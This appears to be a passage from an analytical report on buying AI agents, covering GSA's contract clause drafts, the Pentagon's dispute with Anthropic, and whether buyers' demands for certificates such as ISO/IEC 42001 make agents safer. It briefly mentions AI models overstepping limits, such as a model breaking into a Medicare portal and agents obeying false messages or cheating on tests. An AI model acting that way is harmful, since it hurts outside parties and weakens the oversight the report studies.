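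The 72-hour deadlines start only when the seller learns of a problem. A similar term could have cut OpenAI's 29-day delay in reporting the Medicare breach to three days, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. Delays can also add up along a supply chain. If a model developer, a hosting company and a seller each have 72 hours to notify the next party, the customer may wait nine days. The customer could ask the seller to impose 24-hour deadlines on its suppliers.

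GSA's incident notice also concerns harm to government data. Mondaq (2026) reports that the June draft covered any incident affecting a contractor that handled such data, while the September text covers only incidents affecting the model that may compromise the data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. If an agency's research agent broke into a hospital's website without affecting the agency's own data, the seller might have no duty to report this as an incident, though the agency would want to know. A customer that buys an agent able to act on outside systems should ask for notice of any unauthorised action, whoever owns the affected system.

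### Flow-down to the companies behind the seller

A seller often depends on another company's model, and it can report only what it learns. A *flow-down* term in a contract requires a supplier to impose the same duty on its own suppliers. Under the GSA clause, the seller must flow down the relevant duties to subcontractors that handle government data while they design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI. The seller remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

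GSA arrived at this rule after objections to its June draft, which set different duties for companies that develop a model, host it, adapt it or deliver the finished product. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," according to FedScoop.

Andrews's principle works well for data leaks, because a company that never receives the data can't leak it, but less well for faults in behaviour. Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so a seller can run such a model on its own servers. The developer then handles no customer data and has no duties under the flow-down rule. The seller controls when the model changes, but if the developer later discovers that the model obeys a certain kind of false message, the rule doesn't require it to tell the seller.

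GSA also requires the seller to use "best efforts" to check these subcontractors. According to Legal 500, the seller may use the subcontractors' own statements and existing audit reports or certificates to show that it has done so. This saves work, but an agency that wants evidence of how the model behaves has to ask for it separately or run the tests itself.

### Oversight, recorded steps and the right to suspend

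The clause requires a model to give the government "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, intervention and traceability, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. An agent's seller must therefore supply something like an approval button or an off switch, but the clause doesn't require anyone to use it. The seller could also refuse to build an expensive control on the grounds that it isn't "commercially reasonable".

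When a system reasons, retrieves information or acts in several steps, it must also provide a summary of the steps it records. Users can see the summary on screen if the product has a user interface, and administrators can obtain it as an audit trail through a documented software connection. The refund agent's summary might be "read complaint, found order, paid $80". A reader would see that the agent never checked the delivery date.

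The clause requires only recorded steps, not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. This is a good choice because a customer can check a recorded step, such as an $80 payment, against the payment system. Its weakness is that a seller whose system records very little has little to summarise. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) listed minimum contents, including which model handled a request and why, and links to the sources it used. The model's name would be particularly useful to a customer whose seller switches between an expensive model and a cheap one.

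Customers should also settle who owns the logs. The March draft counted logs and metadata as government data, which the government owns. Mondaq reports that the September text excludes logs and metadata from the definition of the model's outputs. The seller's duty to hand over government data at the end of a contract may therefore not cover them. A retailer with similar terms could leave a seller and lose the records it needed to answer a consumer's complaint from the previous month.

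Under the clause, the government may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. The March draft let the government use its own benchmarks and keep them secret. Baker Botts (2026), a law firm, objected that a seller could lose business over a test it had never seen and could not challenge. That is a real drawback, but a seller that knows the questions can adjust its product to pass the test. The retailer could keep its 300 borderline requests secret, show the seller the ones the agent fails, and replace those with new ones before the next test.

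Finally, the government can suspend use of the model "at any time", so an official who sees something alarming can act without first proving a fault. A private customer can usually stop using an agent, but it may have to keep paying. The retailer's contract should stop fees during any suspension that follows a failed test or an incident. Otherwise a manager who is unsure about the agent has a small financial reason to leave it running.

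Under GSA's liability term, the seller may owe the cost of removing the system if the government ends a contract because of the seller's failings. The amount is capped at 25 per cent of the affected order, which would be $500,000 on a $2 million order. The term doesn't commit the seller to compensating people for an agent's mistakes.

Federal sellers face a further risk that the retailer's seller doesn't. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government while breaking an important condition of its contract can owe three times the damage. An employee who knows about it can bring the case, and Baker Botts counts 1,297 new cases of that kind in the 2025 financial year. The firm was warning about the March draft, but the Act applies to federal contracts generally. It gives a seller's staff a reason to report a broken promise, whereas a retailer would have to discover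 one itself.

### What the European Union's model clauses add

Public bodies in the European Union have had voluntary model clauses for buying AI since 2023. The clauses are based on terms that the City of Amsterdam wrote for its own purchases. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission revised them in 2025 to match the AI Act. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems.

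The full version covers many of the same subjects as GSA's clause, including logs, human oversight and audits. It also obliges the supplier to help the public body explain an individual decision to the person it affects. Such a duty would be valuable to a consumer whose refund an agent has refused, but a customer thinking only about its own losses might leave it out. The model clauses leave liability and payment to the main contract, so a buyer that attaches them still has to negotiate the terms sellers resist most.

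### Three versions of one clause

GSA's first draft of the clause, published on 6 March 2026, would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the seller or the companies behind it. Sellers would not have had to retrain their models. Baker Botts interpreted the ban as aimed at the filters, standing instructions and restrictions on use that a company places around a model. The clause would have overridden any conflicting company terms.

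The June draft dropped both demands. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the draft limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA also removed the ban on refusals. FedScoop, MeriTalk and Legal 500 mention neither demand in their accounts of the September text.

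| Subject | March draft | June draft | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Companies behind the seller | The seller answers for all of them | Separate duties for four roles | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
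| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for US models | Preference for US models, with exceptions for some open ones |
| Content of answers | Commercial efforts to be truthful and nonpartisan | A duty to follow the same "unbiased AI principles" | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Suspension | Until the seller fixes the problem | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system | No cap | A cap, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | A cap of 25 per cent of the affected order |

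Most of these changes favoured sellers, who had objected strongly. TechNet (2026), a technology trade group, argued in April that companies would have to rebuild their commercial products and renegotiate licences with their own suppliers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) warned that heavy burdens could drive companies out of the government market and leave agencies "less, not more, secure". BSA, which represents software companies, complained that most of the duties concerned measures that only a model's original developer controls.

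BSA's objection is the most persuasive, because a duty that a company cannot perform produces no evidence. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to answer for its model developer's compliance with every term, even though it bought access to the model through a standard online agreement it could not negotiate. Such a company might sign anyway and hope the developer complies, leaving the government with a promise the company could not back up.

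The warning about companies leaving is harder to judge because trade groups have a strong incentive to make it. On 28 October, nine days after the final clause took effect, MeriTalk (2026) reported that GSA had expanded a deal giving federal agencies access to Anthropic's model Claude. At least one leading developer has therefore stayed, but this doesn't show whether it would have done so under the March terms.

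Sellers did not get everything they wanted. The September text still overrides their commercial agreements, as Mondaq notes, and it broadens the right to suspend. In August, PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed the June draft's narrower licence but asked for changes to flow-down duties for developers that publish their models' weights. GSA exempted only *fully open* models, whose developers also publish their code and data, and only from the rules on foreign control.

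The ban on refusals also deserved to be dropped because it might have forced models to give the government confident but wrong answers. Baker Botts pointed out that the March draft also required truthful answers, and that a model may refuse because its developer has found it unreliable on a subject. But refusals can be faults. If a pharmacy's refund agent won't discuss any order that contains medicine, the pharmacy will reasonably ask the seller to change it. Customers and sellers settle such questions routinely, and they become difficult only when the restriction protects someone other than the customer.

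### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the week of the March draft, the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused a very similar demand. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted that it not be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) puts the value of Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon at $200 million.

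A customer that dislikes a seller's terms can normally buy elsewhere, but the supply chain risk declaration also let the Pentagon stop its other contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) says the label is normally for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the government's case in that interview on 20 November. He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who is in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". He argued that relying on a product is a risk if neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers can use it for what they need. The restrictions he described sound much broader than the two limits Anthropic describes, and the disagreement about what the terms forbade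 makes both sides' claims harder to assess.

The Pentagon's argument has some merit even on Anthropic's narrower account. An army can't easily plan operations that depend on a tool that might refuse an order halfway through, or whose maker might change the rules next year. One can also argue that in a democracy the law should set the limits on military force, and that a private company has no mandate to add more.

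Anthropic replies that openly stating its limits in a contract the Pentagon was free to reject is nothing like sabotage. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises its request for a rehearing, in which Anthropic says the ruling against it puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. It also says the government retaliated against the company for its public statements about AI safety and gave it no proper hearing beforehand.

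Two courts have reached opposite results, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation. She called the government's reasoning an "empty invocation of national security", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the designation.

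On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The designation rests on a 2018 law about people who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that the list describes hostile acts, so "manipulate" must also imply bad intent. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and said that Anthropic's actions mattered, not its reasons. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive people. Henderson wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable.

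The facts were also in dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that test, almost every seller of an agent has the same power over its customers. The retailer's seller could change the refund agent overnight so that it refunds less, so the retailer wants notice of changes and the right to stay on a version it has tested. The law firm thinks the ruling could reach well beyond AI, for example to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills.

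Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests seldom succeed, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects this one to, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December, so the designation remains in force.

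The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic shows how slow an exit can be. The Pentagon still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks with Anthropic had collapsed. In September, six months after the designation, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was still under way. The Pentagon has far more money and staff than a retailer, though its systems are also far more complicated. To leave quickly, a customer needs a second model that it has already tested, as well as a contractual right to leave.

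The dispute also affects companies that had no part in it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in federal work, report that use and perhaps end it. A manufacturer that supplies the Pentagon might have to replace the model behind an agent, even if the agent passed all of the manufacturer's tests. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), though no court has confirmed the figure.

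Both the Pentagon and GSA used their buying power to ask sellers for fewer restrictions, and GSA did so in the same draft that required audit trails, incident reports and government testing. A customer may see a safeguard as a defect in the product if it protects only other people, as a limit on surveillance does. GSA withdrew its demand after the whole industry objected in public. The Pentagon, which was dealing with a single company and could invoke national security, has so far kept both its demand and the designation.

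## Whether buyers' demands spread standards and reduce harm

The Pentagon used its buying power to seek fewer restrictions on an AI model. A more hopeful theory is that buyers will mostly demand safer agents, and that sellers will provide them to avoid losing business. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) sets out this theory and discusses four ways in which markets can govern AI: insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence. Each makes risk expensive, so a careless company pays more, sells less or struggles to raise money.

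The largest procurement example that Moreira Tomei and colleagues give is the US military, whose annual budget of $916 billion exceeds the total spending of most countries. Its suppliers, including foreign companies, must follow detailed rules on safety, performance and reporting. Walmart and Apple also set conditions on labour and product quality for suppliers around the world. Moreira Tomei and colleagues think that buyers of AI could have similar influence, and that sellers would benefit, because many companies hold back from AI when they can't judge its risks. They do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

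For AI agents, the argument depends on five premises:

1. Buyers ask sellers for evidence of safety.
2. The evidence separates safer agents from less safe ones.
3. Careless sellers cannot obtain it cheaply.
4. Buyers refuse to buy when it is missing.
5. Meeting the standard changes what agents do in use.

If buyers ask for certificates and turn away sellers that lack them, standards will spread. Harm will fall only if the other three premises are also at least partly true.

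### How ISO 9000 and SOC 2 spread

Buyers have already spread ISO 9000, a family of international quality management standards. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns a company's procedures rather than its products. By December 2003, more than 560,000 sites in 152 countries held certificates.

Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, tested a common explanation for the growth of ISO 9000 certification. In this account, European companies were the first to seek certificates in large numbers, and they then required them from their suppliers, including those abroad. Companies in the suppliers' countries that did not export to Europe later adopted the standard too. Corbett identified four conditions that must all hold for the explanation to be right, and tested them with survey data from more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. The results fit the view that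 certification spread partly up supply chains, from buyers to suppliers.

This is good evidence that buyers can spread a standard across borders, though a survey can't establish how far ISO 9000 would have spread without them. A count of certificates also doesn't show whether certified companies made better products.

SOC 2 became routine without any general law requiring it. It grew out of SAS 70, an American auditing standard from 1992 that helped accountants rely on the controls of outside firms such as payroll processors. Buyers of online software began asking for SAS 70 reports as proof of security, though the reports were not meant for that, and in 2011 the AICPA introduced SOC 2 to meet the demand. According to Singh, in *The certificate you did not list*, large buyers then refused to sign contracts without a SOC 2 report, and it became "a ticket to enter the room".

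Singh offers this as personal experience and gives no data, but the habit could plausibly sustain itself. Once most sellers had a report, a procurement officer who didn't ask for one risked blame if something went wrong. Sellers that had paid for a report also had reason to encourage buyers to ask for one, because this kept out rivals without one.

### Microsoft's supplier rules

ISO/IEC 42001 has not become routine in this way. Microsoft is the clearest case of a large buyer that uses it, but Microsoft does not require the certificate. Under Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), a supplier of AI systems must provide independent assurance that it meets the AI section of Microsoft's data protection requirements. The supplier can either hire an assessor to check this or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

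According to Schellman, Microsoft used to require the certificate from suppliers with sensitive uses of AI, such as those with legal or psychological effects on individuals. It introduced this rule in version 10 of its requirements, along with the AI section. Microsoft kept the rule in version 11, where examples of sensitive use included credit scoring and medical diagnosis. The rule is absent from version 12. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) describes the other changes.

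| Subject | Version 11 | Version 12 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI suppliers that need independent assurance | Companies that own or control an AI system | Also companies that deploy or operate one |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Compulsory for sensitive uses, optional otherwise | Optional |
| Assessor for the AI section | One from Microsoft's preferred list | Any assessor with suitable qualifications |
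| Simulated attacks before deployment | Required | No longer required |
| Prohibited AI practices | No separate requirement | Suppliers may not use them in work for Microsoft |

Microsoft asks suppliers for evidence that they follow the rules, and enforces this by giving each supplier a green or red status. Its purchasing software blocks new orders within the programme's scope for suppliers with red status, and a new supplier can't start work until it complies, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* web page.

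The evidence is weaker than the enforcement. The supplier chooses and pays its assessor. It must correct every failure before the assessor's letter goes to Microsoft, and the letter may not mention any requirement the supplier cannot meet. The corrections are useful, but Microsoft could not tell from the letters alone whether a supplier passed at once or had 20 faults to fix. Version 12 also drops the requirement for simulated attacks, which addressed how an AI system behaves more directly than most other requirements did. Schellman sees the new version mainly as a consolidation, but for AI agents, Microsoft now asks more companies for assurance that covers attacks less thoroughly.

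### Who holds ISO/IEC 42001

Many of the best-known holders of ISO 42001 certification are large technology companies. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* (2026) collects their announcements, and Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues* covers Microsoft's.

| Holder | Date | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
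| Amazon Web Services | November 2024 | Four services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Its AI management system |
| Microsoft | March 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| ServiceNow | December 2025 | ServiceNow AI, including agents that use other companies' models |
| OpenAI | Listed on its security page in 2026 | Consumer and business AI products and models |

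There are few reliable figures on adoption beyond these names. Boston Consulting Group said in January 2026 that it was among the first 100 organisations worldwide to gain the certificate, which suggests that few others held it when the firm qualified. Bright Defense, which sells help with compliance, calls the standard a "vendor requirement" in its headline but acknowledges that it remains voluntary. The company found no verified global adoption rate and leaves open how soon buyers will ask for the certificate by default.

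Audit firms expect demand to grow. A-LIGN's *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes* predicts that an ISO 42001 certificate will become a normal condition of doing business within two years, because prospective customers increasingly ask sales teams about AI. A-LIGN also concedes that the market may not have fully caught up. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, report interest from law firms, medical device makers and advertising agencies as well as software companies. Audit firms see many prospective clients, so they may notice a trend early, but they also earn money from the certificates.

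BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* notes that companies seek formal certification less often when they use AI only internally. If companies sought certification mainly to control AI better, an internal agent with access to payroll would be as good a reason to certify as an agent for sale. The difference suggests that many companies want the certificate to show customers. This supports the idea that buyers' requests spread the standard, but companies with that motive also have a reason to do no more than the audit demands.

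Other buyers may ask for much less than Microsoft does. *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*, an online guide, summarises a September 2025 survey of 136 organisations by Ethisphere, a business ethics company, and its partners. Only 15 per cent had AI clauses in their codes of conduct for suppliers, and only 14 per cent had audited at least half of their suppliers. These figures are second-hand and more than a year old, and a company could put its AI conditions in a contract instead of a code. Still, they suggest that evidence about AI is not yet a standard condition of sale.

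### Whether the evidence picks out safer agents

By requiring a certificate, buyers can probably exclude the worst-run sellers. A seller that cannot list its own agents would struggle to pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and would be a poor choice to handle refunds.

The certificate is much less useful for comparing sellers that have passed. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold one, so it doesn't help a retailer choose between agents built on their models. Microsoft says that the 2026 audit of Copilot produced no findings or requests for improvement. That result could reflect excellent management or an undemanding auditor, and a buyer who sees only the result cannot tell which.

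The certificate's scope further weakens the evidence, because it covers OpenAI's consumer and business products, while the model that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one. The breach therefore probably fell outside the certificate and does not show that the audit was wrong. But a buyer who took the certificate as evidence of care throughout OpenAI would have been mistaken.

Evidence about behaviour distinguishes agents better, as the wide differences in Gray Swan's cheating and prompt injection tests showed. The second premise holds only if buyers ask for such evidence as well as certificates. Few of the demands described so far ask for test results like these, and Microsoft's latest rules have moved slightly in the opposite direction.

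### Competition among standards

Sellers can choose among several kinds of evidence. Zeltser notes that the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no direct route to certification, so a seller can say it follows the framework without anyone having checked. He advises buyers to look for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, which is reasonable for a bank, but a small seller may be unable to pay for both.

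Competition could improve the standards. AIUC-1 exists partly because SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 left out risks such as prompt injection, and other publishers may now have to respond. The standards also overlap, which saves some work. Manimbo and Sigman explain, for example, that AIUC-1 builds on ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework.

Competition could also make standards easier to meet, because sellers pay for the assessments and buyers only read the results. Suppose a buyer accepts any "recognised AI certificate". One costs $80,000 and includes test attacks on the agent, while another costs $30,000 and requires only documents. Even a careful seller has a reason to choose the cheaper one, and a standards publisher that made its tests harder would lose customers to the others. The buyer can avoid encouraging this by naming the evidence it wants, such as results from attacks on the version being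 sold, and accepting any certificate that includes it.

Moreira Tomei and colleagues link their argument to Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for *regulatory markets*, in which private regulators compete to supply oversight. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the government sets the required outcomes and licenses the regulators. Licensing could stop regulators from competing by being lenient if the government checked results and withdrew licences from regulators that failed. In the market for AI certificates, no public authority checks whether certified agents cause less harm.

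### What a certificate costs a careless seller

A buyer can learn from a certificate when only careful sellers find it worth getting. Economists call this signalling. Michael Spence worked out the idea in 1973 for job applicants, who can use education to show employers their ability if less able people find it harder to complete.

Suppose a contract is worth $300,000 to any seller before the cost of certification, and the buyer accepts only certified sellers. A careful seller already tests its agent and keeps good logs, so certification costs it $80,000. A careless seller would have to set up testing and logging from scratch, which would cost it $400,000.

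| | Careful seller | Careless seller, demanding certificate | Careless seller, easy certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the contract | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of the certificate | $80,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Gain from certifying | $220,000 | −$100,000 | $200,000 |

When the certificate is demanding, only the careful seller applies, so the buyer can rely on it. If the careless seller can get the certificate for $100,000, perhaps by buying a set of policies and choosing a lenient auditor, both apply. If 60 of every 100 sellers are careful, then every seller with the demanding certificate is careful, but only 60 per cent of those with the easy one are, the same share as if the buyer had not asked for a certificate. The careful and the careless seller together spend $180,000 on the easy certificate, and the buyer learns nothing from it about which of them is careful.

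The certificate works in this example only if the value of the business lies between the two sellers' costs of obtaining it. This condition is harder to meet when a standard succeeds, because a seller can show one certificate to many customers. A careless seller would not spend $400,000 to win a single $300,000 contract, but it would gain $200,000 by spending the same amount to win two. As more buyers ask for a certificate, careless sellers have more reason to obtain it, even if the audit gets no easier. Something similar may have happened to SOC 2, in addition to the pressure for quick audits that Zeltser describes.

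The cost of certification may also differ for reasons unrelated to how careful a company is. Manimbo and Sigman note that companies with an existing management system for information security can often adapt it and reach ISO/IEC 42001 faster. An established software company that built its new agent carelessly might therefore pay less for the certificate than a start-up that tests its agent thoroughly but has never written a formal policy. Buyers who relied on the certificate would then be selecting companies for their experience with audits.

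Checks after the sale can again separate careful sellers from careless ones. Suppose the easy certificate still costs a careless seller $100,000, but the buyer tests the agent in use and cancels the contract, before paying, if it performs badly. The careless seller will stay away if the test has more than a two-thirds chance of exposing it. At 70 per cent, it expects to earn $90,000 from the contract (30 per cent of $300,000), less than the certificate cost. A careful seller whose agent passes still gains $220,000. Independent rechecking was also part of the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat report more truthfully.

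With two customers, this protection depends on whether they share their test results. If each keeps its result to itself, the careless seller expects to earn $180,000 from the two contracts and will buy the certificate after all. If the seller loses both contracts when either customer's test exposes it, it has only a 9 per cent chance of keeping them (0.3 × 0.3), and its expected income falls to $54,000. A contract term that let customers share test results would therefore do more to discourage careless sellers than a slightly harder audit. Sellers will resist it, since a competitor could spread a misleading result.

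The cost of certification is harder for small sellers to bear. The refund agent costs the retailer $9,600 a year, so a careful seller would need nine such customers to cover an $80,000 certificate from a year's fees, even with no other costs. With five customers it couldn't afford the certificate, while a careless seller with 500 could afford even the $400,000 version. Moreira Tomei and colleagues concede that the cost of complying with US military procurement rules keeps some companies out and may reduce competition. For a small seller, the retailer could accept the results of its own trial in place of a certificate.

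### Whether buyers walk away

Microsoft's red status shows that a large buyer can turn suppliers away automatically, but it is much less clear whether most buyers do. In *AI Vendor Race*, a report for the research firm Gartner, Lee (2026) finds that chief executives of technology companies rank AI security and risk last among their urgent strategic priorities. They would probably rank it higher if they were regularly losing contracts over safety. Lee also argues that better safeguards would speed up sales by removing friction for buyers. Both points suggest that buyers' worries delay sales more often than they end them, though chief executives may still consider security and risk important even if other priorities are more urgent.

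Price is a competing concern for buyers. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) covers a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, who say American companies are adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

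These purchases show that many buyers value a low price and that the missing assurance, if the buyers noticed it, did not stop them from buying. The purchases don't show that the buyers ignored safety, because a company that downloads a model can test it privately for as long as it likes and keep the same version for years, which it can't always do with a model on a developer's servers. The chairs' remedy would itself use the government's buying power, but it would exclude models by their country of origin rather than by how they behave in tests.

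Moreira Tomei and colleagues help explain such choices with a formula for the *risk-adjusted value* of an investment, E(X) − λσ(X). E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary, and λ is how strongly the buyer dislikes that variation.

Suppose a cheap refund agent would save the retailer $30,000 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000 because its mistakes are hard to predict. A better-tested agent would save $24,000, with a standard deviation of $5,000. The retailer values each agent at its average saving minus λ times the standard deviation. If λ is 0.5, the cheap agent is worth $20,000 a month and the tested one $21,500, so the retailer buys the tested one. If λ is 0.2, the values are $26,000 and $23,000, so it buys the cheap one. The retailer prefers the tested agent when λ is above 0.4.

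Moreira Tomei and colleagues say that λ is low during hype, when companies underestimate how much the risk matters to them. The retailer is therefore least likely to insist on evidence during a rush to buy agents, which is also when careless sellers have the most to gain. Moreira Tomei and colleagues hope that standardised disclosure will correct this by giving buyers better information. Disclosure would help a buyer that misjudges σ(X), but it would do little for one that knowingly accepts the risk because its competitors have.

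A cautious buyer needs alternatives, but many sellers build on models from a few leading developers, so a retailer that rejects one seller may end up with another agent that uses the same model. If the retailer pays $800 a month and a quarter of that reaches the model developer, the developer would lose $200 a month if it refused a request for test results and the retailer left. A retailer with so little influence depends on what larger customers demand. It can benefit from those demands, because an improvement that a developer makes for one large customer may reach every agent that uses the model.

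Small buyers can also combine their demands. The GovAI Coalition, the alliance behind the AI FactSheet, now has more than 600 public organisations as members. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, sellers have to complete a FactSheet before they can join the Coalition or sell to its member agencies. A town of 20,000 people could hardly have obtained such a form alone. But more than half of the FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues studied contained no performance results, so the Coalition's members got sellers to submit the form but not to answer its most important questions.

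### What companies do after certification

If certificates reliably identified careful sellers, buyers who asked for them would choose better among existing agents. But this would not necessarily make any agent safer, and careless sellers would continue to supply everyone who didn't ask. The fifth premise holds only if companies change how they work to meet the standard.

Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, distinguish between substantive implementation, in which a company follows a standard in its daily work, and symbolic implementation, in which it only holds the certificate. They found that ISO-certified companies in China chose how fully to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, what penalties they expected from customers and what they were able to do.

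This supports the argument for buyers' influence but corrects its usual form. Customers affected behaviour by watching and being ready to punish, while the certificate alone guaranteed little. A factory's customer can inspect goods when they arrive, but an agent's mistakes may go unnoticed, so symbolic implementation could be easier to hide. The retailer's closest equivalent to inspecting goods is its monthly sample of refunds. If the seller knows about the sample and knows that five wrong refunds will breach the contract, it has a reason to keep its controls working after the auditor has left.

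Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, looked at what happened after companies adopted ISO 9001, the standard in the ISO 9000 family that companies certify against. They studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching adopters with similar non-adopters. Adopters were more likely to stay in business, and those that survived grew faster in sales and employment. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

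The growth in sales is consistent with customers rewarding certification, but well-run companies may have been more likely to seek it, and matching cannot remove every such difference. The injury results, which bear more directly on harm, are modest. ISO 9001 covers quality rather than safety at work, so it shouldn't be expected to reduce injuries much. ISO/IEC 42001 at least requires companies to assess the risks of their AI.

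The number of injuries can fall without their total cost falling much, because a few serious injuries can account for most of the expense. Suppose a factory has 20 minor injuries a year at $500 each and one serious injury that costs $50,000. If better procedures prevent four minor injuries, the number of injuries falls by about 19 per cent, but costs fall by only 3 per cent, from $60,000 to $58,000. An agent's losses may follow the same pattern. Regular reviews could reduce the number of small wrong refunds but still miss a faulty update that pays out $45,000 in a day, so a buyer should ask for the size of past failures as well as their number.

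Moreira Tomei and colleagues give a more encouraging example. Zoom, the video-call company, was criticised for weak encryption when its use surged during the pandemic. It hired outside firms, including Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine its security, and then introduced end-to-end encryption, which prevents even Zoom from listening to a call. The firms examined the product rather than management procedures, and the product itself changed afterwards. But pressure came not only from customers but also from the US Federal Trade Commission, which accused Zoom of misleading users about its encryption. In a settlement announced in November 2020, Zoom agreed to set up a security programme.

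Their other example of a company changing course is BP, whose Deepwater Horizon well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. BP's shares lost 55 per cent of their value, or $105 billion. Investors demanded fuller disclosure and better safety after the disaster, when the harm to other people had already lost the investors money.

Much of the harm that agents do to outsiders, such as the courier falsely accused of theft, will never reach the buyer in this way. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) leaves out such harm unless someone deliberately includes it. The retailer's procurement team could do everything the argument assumes, buy the agent with the fewest wrong refunds, and still leave the courier no better off. A law that made the retailer compensate the courier would add that loss to the retailer's calculation and give the team a financial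 reason to ask sellers how often their agents accuse people falsely.
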